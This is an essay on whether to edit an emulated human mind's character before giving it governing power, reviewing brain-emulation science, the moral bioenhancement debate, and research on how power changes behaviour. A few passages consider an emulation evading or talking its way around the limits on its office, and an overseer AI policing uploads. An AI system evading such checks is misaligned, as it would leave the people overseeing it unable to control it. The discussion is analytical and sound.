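# Moral enhancement of emulated minds before granting them power

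## What is proposed and what it assumes

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would reproduce the workings of one person's brain in software, closely enough for the software to think and act as that person would. The resulting program is called an emulation, or upload, and the biological person whose brain was copied is called the original. Several writers expect that emulations, if they are ever made, could become very powerful, because software can run fast and is easy to copy. One proposed response is to alter an emulation's character before giving it authority, so that it is kinder, fairer or more self-controlled than the original. The idea draws on neuroscience research into copying brains and on a debate in moral philosophy about improving people's motives by biological means.

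Suppose a region of a few million people has a respected administrator who has spent thirty years running first its hospitals and then its finances. Her colleagues trust her, though they know she is short-tempered when people cross her. She has volunteered her brain for scanning at her death, and the regional assembly intends to let her emulation govern, running 1,000 times faster than a human brain. One calendar day would then last about two years and nine months for the emulation, and a month would last a human lifetime. If a minister took one minute to answer a question, the emulation would wait what felt like nearly 17 hours. Before the handover, the laboratory offers to make an edit, which is a deliberate change to the emulation's parameters or connections rather than one produced by ordinary experience. The edit would weaken her temper and strengthen her sense of fairness. The administrator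 is the candidate, first as a person and then as an emulation, and the assembly has to decide whether to accept the offer.

### What an emulation is

"Emulation" has a stricter sense than "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation gives the same outputs because it carries out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of physical detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write much like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for editing because engineers could train a chatbot on the administrator's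 speeches and letters and then make it milder without changing any of the processes that made her lose her temper.

Making an emulation takes four steps: scanning the brain, reconstructing its wiring, building a model and running it. With present methods, scanning destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. To reconstruct the wiring, software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another).

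A connectome leaves out a good deal, including the exact strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. The modelling step has to supply these, from recordings of the living brain where there are any and from the literature or guesswork where there are none. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, sets out the simplest version. Let A_ij be the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory. The modeller sets the strength of each connection to

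w_ij = g × A_ij

where g is a single constant for the whole brain, which the modeller finds by trial and error. Every neuron gets the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. Each model neuron adds up its inputs while the total slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total crosses the threshold. Running the model means computing all this moment by moment, while other programs feed in sensory signals and turn the output into movement or speech. In a model of this kind, an edit would be a change to some of these numbers.

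Once a brain is a running program, its operators can do four things to it that medicine cannot do to a living brain, or can do only crudely. Saving stores the emulation's complete state at one moment. Restarting runs the emulation again from that saved state, with no memory of anything that came after it. Copying starts two or more emulations from the same saved state, with the same memories and motives, and they diverge as their experiences differ. Editing changes the stored numbers. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) noted that such edits could mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. If a drug made the living administrator colder, the harm would be done by the time her doctors noticed. A laboratory could save her emulation first, try the edit on a copy and discard that copy if the edit went wrong, though the copy might object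 to being discarded.

### Where the technology stands

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 percent of the whole brain. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, researchers had fully proofread only 104 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least 2,000 times what a mouse brain would need. The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than eight trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

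Recording brain activity lags behind mapping brain structure. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*, mostly at speeds too slow to catch individual spikes. They expect physical limits to prevent such recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore require working out how neurons behave from how they look and connect, which is an unsolved problem.

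The field has got furthest with the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, the first map to join a fly's brain to its nerve cord through an intact neck. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with artificial intelligence helping to stitch the images together. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from UKRI, the British public research funder, adds that the nervous system is the size of a poppy seed, has 124 million synaptic connections and took seven electron microscopes a year to image. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

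Several groups have tried to simulate a fly's brain from its connectome. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how it was built. A model of about 140,000 neurons, based on an earlier map of a female fly's brain, exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. Taste and dust in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. A few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain then control steering, speed, grooming and feeding. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements.

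Eon had described its fly brain as "uploaded", and other neuroscientists objected. One of them told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the same body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Another team used a worm's wiring to make a fly's body walk. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly. After the male fly's connectome came out, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find, concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of one game-playing fly had trained it so heavily on a single piece of music that it failed on others.

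Eon Systems itself listed more telling limits. Its model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes, internal states such as hunger or arousal, and plasticity, the change in connections through which brains form memories. An emulated administrator would need all of these. Without memory formation, she could not learn from a bad decision or even follow a long meeting. A model without fatigue or memory of recent insults also could not reveal a temper that flares under those conditions.

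Speed is a further obstacle. Even with simplified neurons, simulating a mammal-sized brain in real time strains the memory of present computers and the links between their processors, so the 1,000-fold speedup is an assumption about future hardware. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever come, but that AI could shorten the wait by automating some of the research. Until emulations exist, evidence about editing a person's character must come from people with biological brains.

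### Moral bioenhancement

Moral bioenhancement is the use of biological means, such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change, to improve a person's moral motives or conduct. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, use the term for genetic and other biological means of making people morally better. Douglas (2008) gives the most careful definition in *Moral Enhancement*: a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one may reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. Because the definition compares whole sets of motives, an alteration can count as an enhancement even if one motive gets worse. It can also count if it was reasonably expected to improve her motives but fails to. Meeting the definition does not guarantee better conduct, because a person with better motives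 may still act badly.

Moral theories disagree about which motives are good, so Douglas looked for emotions whose weakening would count as an improvement on any plausible theory. His examples of such "counter-moral emotions" are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Both are usually bad motives in themselves and can also interfere with sympathy and clear reasoning. He admitted exceptions, since sudden aggression may be the right response to seeing a stranger attacked in the street. He also noted that the best motive depends on a person's role. For example, legal reasoning suits a judge and love suits a parent. The administrator is about to change roles, so an edit that would have made her a better colleague may not make her a better ruler.

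The idea of treating the powerful in particular is older than this literature. In 1971 Kenneth Clark, then president of the American Psychological Association, told its annual meeting that leaders and would-be leaders should have to accept a biochemical treatment to stop them using power destructively. Time's *A Pill for Peace?* asked who would dispense the drugs and remarked that if the treatment were voluntary, those who most needed it would refuse. Clark later recalled, in the oral-history interview Columbia University Libraries' *Kenneth Clark* (2006), that 90 percent of the press clippings he received from around the world were negative. Philosophers took up the general idea in 2008. Douglas offered it as a counterexample to the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defended it the same year as a response to danger. As *Towards a systematic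 evaluation of moral bioenhancement* summarizes their argument, technology has outrun a moral psychology that cares mostly about the near future and about people close to us. John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must in large part consist of better thinking.

### From people to emulations

Shulman approached emulations from economics. Copies of one saved state share its values, and if each copy is replaced by a fresh one after a short period of work, those values never drift. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of such copies. Shulman thought this could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. He also expected competition to reward risky alterations to emulations, including ones that changed their values. He concluded that the best course might be to try to make the first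 emulations benevolent through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He did not say exactly what cultivation would involve, but it seems to include edits, because earlier in the paper he described altering emulations' software to make them more productive and added that the same methods could produce trusted motivations. Copying would make a mistake in such an edit more serious for the administrator's region. If the region needed ten thousand officials and started them all from one edited state, they would all share any mistake in the edit.

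*3. Uploading* (Dearnaley, 2023) calls it dangerously false to assume that a human mind needs no correction because it already has human values. A person can have human desires without caring about other people's, and Dearnaley's example is Stalin. An emulation inherits its original's selfishness and gains speed, backups and copies, which legal systems do not have to deal with when restraining ordinary people. One possible remedy he lists is to require uploads to accept modification that makes them more aligned, meaning more devoted to what is good for others. However, he thinks that making an upload safe to trust with absolute power would be technically harder than doing so for an AI, and that persuading every upload to agree would be a political nightmare. A reader of the essay replied that a laboratory with full access to an emulated brain might get further than one working on an unfamiliar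 artificial network, but conceded that the idea was dystopian.

Dearnaley seems right about inherited faults, and they are the main reason to consider an edit. His pessimism about the technical task is less well supported. He mostly asserts the comparison with AI, and he sets a very high standard, a mind with no self-interested desires. The administrator's assembly could accept a much lower standard if it kept checks on her power.

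Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveyed the ethical issues in making and using emulations, and Bradley and Saad later described what reshaping one might involve. In their story, set in 2080, a company builds an emulation named Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. It places her in staged situations to bring out her values, and whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. One stage alone takes about ten million subjective years, all before the company lets customers use her. Bradley and Saad intend the story as a warning and count ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma. Unlike Emma, who is a composite, the administrator's emulation would remember a particular life and the people in it, so an edit could damage more.

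### What the proposal takes for granted

Editing the administrator's emulation makes sense only if the emulation is faithful. Otherwise, the assembly can't predict what the emulation will do from her thirty years in office, and it might mistake a scanning error for a flaw in her character. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as something to measure separately, after a model has met the minimum for counting as an emulation, and they report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. Anyone discussing the proposal today therefore has to assume the emulation is faithful.

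A second assumption is that the emulation has a mind and can be wronged. Whether software can be conscious is in dispute, and Bradley and Saad direct their argument at systems that merit moral consideration. The danger exists either way. As Shulman pointed out, emulations that behave enough like people could take over almost any of their work whether or not they have mental states, and that work includes governing. If the emulation had no mind, though, nobody would need to ask its permission, and deleting a failed copy would harm no one. It is safer to grant this assumption too, although doing so makes the proposal harder to defend, because the laboratory then owes something to the emulation and to every copy it makes.

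The remaining assumption is that a laboratory could find and change the candidate's traits, meaning her lasting tendencies to feel or act in certain ways. This assumption needs support because it is most of what the laboratory is claiming, and evidence from living people bears on it. Douglas could set the difficulty aside because he was asking only whether moral enhancement is ever permissible. He stipulated that the treatment would only improve the person's motives, along with whatever followed from that psychological change, and that she would choose it freely and for the best possible reasons. The assembly cannot stipulate these things, so it would need grounds for believing that an edit to the candidate's temper had left her memory, judgement and loyalties unchanged, and that she had been free to refuse it.

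## Whether to edit the candidate at all

Even if the laboratory could do exactly what it promises, the assembly would need a reason to change the administrator, because it could instead leave her as she is, choose someone else or let humans keep the powers. Persson and Savulescu make the most developed argument for changing anyone's moral character by biological means, and their argument is about humanity as a whole.

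### The argument and its premises

They begin with an asymmetry between harming and helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Few ever get the chance to save as many, because they would have to be in the right place when a group of people was in danger. Killing also does more harm than rescuing does good. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them destroys everything the person's future would have held, while a rescue secures only one of them.

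Technology increases the harm one agent can do. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain comparable power in this century, for example through engineered viruses. They argue that human moral psychology has not caught up. For most of their history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Their sense of justice still works best inside the group.

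Persson and Savulescu think moral education works too slowly to close the gap between people's moral development and their technology. They argue that people have improved morally very little since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has come. They suggest this is because people need not only to know what is good, but also to be motivated strongly enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism and fear of strangers. They regard altruism and a sense of justice as the central moral dispositions and argue, partly from similarities between identical twins, that both have a biological basis. They conclude that researchers should look for biological means of strengthening these dispositions, alongside education, but admit that such means may come too late.

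In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris disputed Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to do great harm than great good. They had cited a gunman who killed 32 people in a couple of minutes and had said that hardly anyone could save that many so quickly. Harris answered with the airline passenger who overpowered a bomber in December 2009, on a flight carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu replied that such chances are very rare, which seems right for ordinary people. But Harris also pointed out that voting money for vaccines or famine relief takes minutes and can save thousands of lives, and a ruler has chances of that kind every week. The asymmetry between harm and good is therefore smaller for the administrator than for a motorist, though she could still wreck a hospital system much faster than she could build one.

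### One ruler instead of a whole population

Some of the argument is stronger when applied to a single powerful emulation. The administrator would receive the means of mass harm with her appointment, whereas a terrorist has to obtain them. She would also govern millions of people she had never met, the situation to which small-group psychology is least suited.

Editing one mind is also far more manageable than improving a species. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* stresses, as a weakness of the original plan, that if one malevolent person is enough to cause catastrophe, the treatment has to reach everybody, and even then it would only reduce malevolence. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* likewise holds that the treatment would have to cover a whole society to work as claimed. The assembly has one candidate, and the laboratory could edit her before making any copies.

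Two writers have argued for starting with people in office. McConnell, in *Parliament Psychedelic*, supposes that psychedelic drugs turn out to be safe and effective moral enhancers, and compares them with Covid vaccines, which few governments required for every adult but more were willing to require for care workers, who worked close to vulnerable people. He argues that because politicians' decisions affect so many others, a government could require them to be enhanced while leaving citizens free to refuse. Conan (2020), in *Frequently overlooked realistic moral bioenhancement interventions*, would make enhancement a condition of employment for police officers and political leaders. In a passage quoted by Cook (2025), in *Who needs 'moral bioenhancement' most?*, Conan suggests that treating leaders may be the best use of it, because power corrupts. That empirical claim needs its own evidence,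 and a compulsory edit raises problems of consent that a vaccine does not. McConnell also gives a reason to distrust the laboratory's offer, because he expects that adjusting one psychological subsystem will have side effects elsewhere in the brain. He notes that extra empathy, for example, could lead someone to sympathize with an abuser and neglect the victims.

Other premises get weaker. Persson and Savulescu argue that among billions of people, a few are bound to want to do great harm. The administrator is one person, and nothing in her thirty-year record suggests malice. Her known fault is a short temper. Malice is also not the only danger. Harris repeats the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. If the emulation misjudged an epidemic, a stronger sense of fairness would not save anyone. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they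 claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, not sufficient.

The weakest premise in the new setting is that moral enhancement is necessary. Humanity cannot disinvent its weapons, so Persson and Savulescu see no choice but to improve the people who might use them. The assembly, however, has not yet handed over any power, so it would be creating the danger that editing the administrator is meant to reduce.

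### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection applies however well an edit works. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God describes human beings as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that people can know the good and still fail to do it, and that there is no virtue in doing right if one could not have failed. He accepts improving people through education, or through drugs that sharpen thinking in general, but he distrusts direct tampering with moral emotions, partly because he doubts that anyone could target it accurately. Hatred of a racial group and hatred of a torturer are both strong aversions, and a treatment that dulled the first might also dull the second.

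Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, answers the objection that moral enhancement restricts freedom with the case of James, a judge brought up among racists. James knows that his emotional reactions still push him towards harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and he could take a drug that weakens them. He would not obviously lose any freedom, since those reactions keep him from acting on his considered judgement. Douglas concedes that other changes might restrict freedom, such as implanting a powerful desire to give to charity. Even then, he argues, better conduct can be worth the loss, just as a bystander may justifiably stop a murder although this limits the murderer's freedom to do evil.

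Douglas's distinction separates the two changes proposed for the administrator. If she regrets her outbursts, weakening her temper resembles James's drug, while strengthening her sense of fairness beyond anything she has felt before looks more like the implanted desire. Douglas takes the worry about aim more seriously than the worry about freedom, and calls for fine-tuning that suits the person and her circumstances. He cites lobotomy and the electrical brain stimulation of the 1960s as warnings against using crude methods and acting on mistaken moral beliefs.

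Persson and Savulescu tried to refute the objection that moral enhancement takes away freedom. If people can be free even though prior causes settle all their choices, enhancement only makes those causes settle more choices in favour of what people already think right. If freedom requires that prior causes leave some choices open, no treatment can fully control conduct, and freedom survives. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, finds this argument inadequate because freedom is also a relation between people. A teacher owes the pupil reasons, and the pupil can argue back. Someone who alters another person's brain treats that person as an object, even if teaching would have produced the same brain state. Sparrow allows that people who alter themselves may become more autonomous. On his view, much depends on whether the edit is the administrator's own project or the assembly's.

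### The God Machine

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) use a thought experiment to argue that freedom doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Suppose your brain contains a mechanism that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly, but you decide rightly on your own and it never acts. You could not have chosen wrongly, yet you seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because you acted for the same reasons. They extend this to the God Machine, a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter it within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape, not for petty theft. They set this limit because they hold that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent something worse.

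Harris objected that a person with the hidden mechanism is like someone who does not know the door is locked but still is not free to leave the room. Persson and Savulescu answered that anyone who chooses to stay still stays freely. Harris (2016) replied with harder cases in *Moral Blindness*. A government secretly cancels your passport, but you never try to travel. A machine replaces a dying patient's hoarded painkillers with sugar pills, and the patient dies without reaching for them. Harris thinks both people have lost a freedom that mattered to them, and he seems right. But Persson and Savulescu can accept the loss and still say that murder victims would lose more. Pugh (2017) argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than the good conduct we would give up to keep it.

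It is harder to show that people would still deserve praise under such a machine. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* points out that nobody could properly credit themselves or others for refraining from an atrocity, and holds that any direct technological intervention in morality has to answer the same objections. Harris adds that a machine clever enough to judge everyone might reach monstrous conclusions, such as blinding future children to spare them temptation. Persson and Savulescu propose regular review by an elected assembly, but some acts would stay permanently forbidden and others permanently allowed, and the machine would stop any attempt by the members to reclassify them.

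Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build a God Machine for humanity. One for the administrator is a little less far-fetched, because the laboratory would have to monitor only one mind, whose every state is already stored in a computer. The laboratory would still need to recognize a murderous intention among billions of changing numbers. As Persson and Savulescu acknowledge, the machine only blocks certain decisions and improves nobody's motives, whereas the edit would change the administrator's motives and leave her able to do wrong. Their defence of the machine also does not apply to her temper, since it covers atrocities and she has committed none.

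### Whether rulers have the same claim

Harris was defending the freedom of private people. When the administrator loses her temper at home, she mostly risks her own friendships. In office she would be using powers that other people had lent her for their benefit, and it is hard to see how she could have a claim to misuse them. English law makes a similar distinction. A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but under the principle in the 1995 Fewings case, a public body may do only what its legal powers cover or what is reasonably incidental to them. This principle is disputed. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action* contrasts it with an older view, associated with the Malone case, that public bodies keep some freedom to act without specific permission. Even the older view gives officials no right to use that freedom for private ends.

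Sparrow makes a stronger argument, although for another purpose. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. Sparrow concludes that the God Machine would dominate people even when it did not intervene. An emulation with unchecked power would dominate the region's people in the same way, so preserving its freedom to fall would deprive them of their freedom.

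This reasoning supports the laboratory's case less than it might appear to. An emulation edited to be kind and fair would be a kindly master, and her subjects would still depend on her goodwill. Anyone who could edit her again would dominate her, and through her the region. Pettit's example supports limiting the office more than improving the person who holds it. Limits also burden the administrator less, because they take away only powers the office gave her, while an edit would also affect her friendships and private thoughts. She has almost no claim to be free to misuse the office, but she still has some claim to keep her own character, which gives the assembly a reason to try other precautions first.

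### Choosing a better person

The simplest alternative is to find somebody who does not need editing. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, designed a selection process after looking at how institutions choose judges, astronauts and DNA donors. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65, excluding the research team, its relatives, and anyone with a significant brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. The remaining applicants would take a long and deliberately tedious set of tests of personality, values and intelligence. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as funding allowed, so that the team could see how they behaved outside the tests and they had time to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues want someone compassionate, averse to conflict and not much interested in power.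 They would rather upload several people at once, ideally a team of AI safety researchers, in case one goes wrong.

A person's record is better evidence about their mind if the mind hasn't been edited, which is an advantage of selecting candidates rather than editing them. But selection shrinks the pool. An age limit might well exclude the administrator, who is to be scanned at her death after a thirty-year career, and a region could lose its most experienced candidate. Aversion to conflict is also a doubtful virtue in someone who must refuse ministers and stand up to lobbyists.

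The main danger with selection is that nobody can observe how the finalists would behave with great power. They would know that the researchers were watching, and the prize, which Feygin and colleagues describe as a form of immortality, would give them a strong incentive to seem compassionate for a year or two. Even if the process chose well, the ruler might still have ordinary human failings. But selecting a candidate does not rule out editing them later, and a better candidate would need less editing.

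### Moral education at high speed

Persson and Savulescu's complaint that education is too slow is much weaker if the emulation runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain, because a year of study would take it less than nine hours. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, imagine two women who, like the administrator, are quick to lose their tempers. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising until she has become patient and fair. Beth takes a pill and ends up exactly the same. Some people would think less of Beth's improvement. One reply is that, plausibly, nobody should have to suffer mistreatment while Alison works on herself. But an emulated Alison could finish ten years of work in under four days, before she took office, so nobody would have to suffer while she improved.

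Alison learns partly by dealing with other people, but at full speed the administrator would find living people almost motionless. She would need other emulations for company or would have to slow down and give up the advantage of speed. Ten years among a handful of companions could make her stranger instead of wiser, although the laboratory could restore an earlier saved state if she agreed. Weakness of will would also remain, since she may already know that she should not shout at people and still do it. Gordon and colleagues favour a middle course, in which drugs or technology help a person notice and respond to moral reasons without replacing the person's own effort. For an emulation, that might mean a temporary edit that calmed her while she practised patience. This would be easier to defend than a permanent change, but it would still be an edit, with the same risk of side effects.

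### Limits on the office

Societies already rely more on limits than on character. Persson and Savulescu observe that pilots, doctors and chefs are responsible for many lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing their position. Sparrow argues against them that a government that could be trusted with technology for reshaping motives would need strong democratic institutions and educated citizens, and that a society with both might not need the technology.

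Speed makes the usual limits on power harder to apply. If the emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a human, a four-year term would last 4,000 years for her, while a term set at four years of her own experience would end in about 35 hours. If a court took a week to hear a complaint, she would have 19 years of her own time to act on the disputed decision. The assembly could require her to run at human speed, which would make her far easier to supervise but remove most of the reason for appointing an emulation, or it would need overseers who were fast too.

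In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues for a legal system run by a superintelligent AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Somebody would have to align that AI first. He sees aligning AI as the only solution to the problem of uploads, and thinks people who hope uploads will solve AI alignment have it backwards. He also thinks an upload would be technically harder to align than an AI. If he is right, the assembly would do better to spend its effort on aligning the overseer AI than on editing the candidate.

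The commenter who disagreed with Dearnaley was imagining an emergency in which AI alignment had stalled and somebody might soon build a rogue system. In that case, the commenter would edit, monitor and control an upload, relying on existing neuroscience and the laboratory's ability to read and write every part of the emulation. That access alone gives uploads no advantage over artificial networks, because developers can also read and change every number in a network. Any advantage has to come from knowing what the numbers do and from starting with a mind that already has something like a conscience. Dearnaley grants that most people have one, and he judges them less badly misaligned than an AI with an utterly alien goal. But engineers can retrain an artificial network from the beginning if it turns out badly, while the laboratory has to keep the administrator recognizably herself. Neither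 writer offers evidence on how hard the editing would be. Modestly changing a decent person would probably be easier than building a trustworthy AI, but turning her into the selfless being Dearnaley has in mind would probably be harder.

Even with good limits, the emulation might find a way around them or persuade the people who should enforce them not to. A bad temper makes both more likely if she comes to see every check as an insult, which is one of the better reasons to combine limits with an edit.

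### Giving no emulation such power

The assembly could also decline. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American response to the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, considers a world in which uploads dominate the economy. Its author doubts that uploads would keep supporting biological people and worries that they might not be conscious. The article considers holding back research that leads towards uploading, but the same neuroscience and imaging are also useful for medicine and landmine detection.

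Refusing power to an emulation sacrifices much less than stopping the research. The region would keep its human officials, with their own tempers and prejudices, and would forgo whatever a very fast mind might do about an epidemic or a financial crisis. It could still consult the administrator's emulation as an adviser, though officials who came to rely on her answers might end up giving her the power informally. A refusal also would not bind anyone else. If a neighbouring region put an unedited emulation in charge of its army, the dangerous power would exist whatever the assembly decided, and Persson and Savulescu's argument for improving those who hold it would regain much of its strength.

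## What power does to people and what an edit would have to prevent

Proposals to treat political leaders first are based on the belief that power corrupts. Many powerful people do behave badly, but this could have several causes, and the assembly would need a different remedy for each.

Holding office may make fair-minded people selfish. If it does, the administrator's good record is a poor guide to her future, and any replacement would deteriorate in the same way. An edit would have to keep her from changing over years in office, which is a different task from improving her before her first day.

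Power may instead reveal what people were already like. Someone who has always wanted to humiliate his rivals may behave well until nobody can punish him. The fault is then present before the appointment, so the assembly could look for a candidate without it, or the laboratory could try to remove it. The wrong people may also be more likely to seek power, in which case the assembly should change how it recruits. If several of these explanations are true at once, the assembly may need both a better candidate and an edit.

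Experiments can separate some of these explanations. If researchers assign power at random, the powerful group should contain no more unscrupulous people than the other group, so a difference in behaviour cannot come from who sought power. If the difference appears only among people who scored badly on some trait beforehand, power is probably bringing that trait out. To study who seeks power, researchers have to compare people before they get it.

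Two studies tested whether students who want government jobs are more or less honest than others, with opposite results. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students who reported improbably high totals were more likely to want government work. Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark for *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) and found that the more honest students wanted public jobs. Apparently people are drawn to a post by what they expect to get out of it. The administrator's post offers great speed and a kind of survival after death. She may have volunteered to serve the region, to rule it or to go on living, and an edit to her temper would not change any of these motives.

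### The approach and inhibition theory

Much of the research on what power does to people starts from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (2000), a working paper they published in a journal in 2003. They drew on an older account of motivation, which *Avoidant authority* summarizes. In that account, one system in the brain responds to rewards and drives a person towards goals, and another responds to threats with fight, flight or freezing. A third, the inhibition system, becomes active when the same thing could bring both reward and danger, and works to resolve the conflict.

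Powerful people have access to many rewards, and few others can punish or obstruct them. Keltner and his co-authors therefore predicted that power would activate the approach system. They expected powerful people to be in better moods, notice rewards more, think more automatically and act with less restraint. They expected people with little power to feel worse, reason more deliberately, hold back, and attend more to threats and to other people's interests. In the administrator's case, ministers would praise her and nobody would interrupt her. She would notice a plan's possible gains before its risks, and she might give an order on an angry impulse that she once would have checked.

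Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 results from 432 manuscripts, with 269,534 participants, in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, the largest test of the theory. They judged the theory well supported, although power was more closely tied to approach than to reduced inhibition. Power affected behaviour largely through emotion, and less through attention and thinking. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Tyler Sabey, the study's lead author, compared power to caffeine, saying that it strengthens whatever is normally there, from helping and speaking up to aggression and sexual harassment. He advised companies to select the right people or train them before promoting them. That advice fits the view that power reveals character, but power might also change even a good candidate, by lastingly improving their mood and strengthening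 their pull towards rewards.

*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 154 Chinese and English papers and found a modest correlation of 0.20 between power and approach behaviour, so power statistically accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. The correlation was similar for desirable conduct, such as voicing concerns and innovating (0.21), and undesirable conduct, such as dishonesty and aggression (0.19). An edit that blocked the general effect of power could therefore make the administrator safer but also more timid.

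Wei and Jiao also compared people's positions with how powerful they felt. Feeling powerful accounted for 89 percent of the explained variation in approach behaviour, and position for 11 percent. After controlling for the feeling, they found that people in higher positions were more inhibited. Despite these results, it could be a mistake for the laboratory to stop the administrator from feeling powerful. A ruler who did not notice her power could terrify a clerk with a passing remark, and she might not see why she needed supervision.

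Both reviews include surveys as well as experiments, so they show less about causes than their number of participants suggests. In a survey, a confident person may report both feeling powerful and speaking up, without either causing the other. The theory is also unclear about kindness. Wei and Jiao classed helping and altruism as inhibited behaviour, which power should reduce, while Sabey listed helping others among the things that power increases. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) pooled 106 results from 14,871 people whom researchers had briefly made to feel powerful. They found no significant overall effect on helpful behaviour, but the result depended on whether other people could see the behaviour and on the kind of appeal.

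### Attention to other people

A ruler who forgets that other people see things differently could do a great deal of harm without meaning to. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported evidence that power makes people less likely to consider how others see things. They asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over somebody or somebody had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who had written about having power, 33 percent drew an E that was readable to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others.

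In another of their experiments, 42 students read about a colleague who had eaten badly at a restaurant and then emailed the friend who had recommended it to say that it was marvellous. The students knew that the remark was sarcastic, but the friend did not know about the bad meal. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that the friend would catch the sarcasm. The difference was large, with an effect size d of 0.77. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores.)

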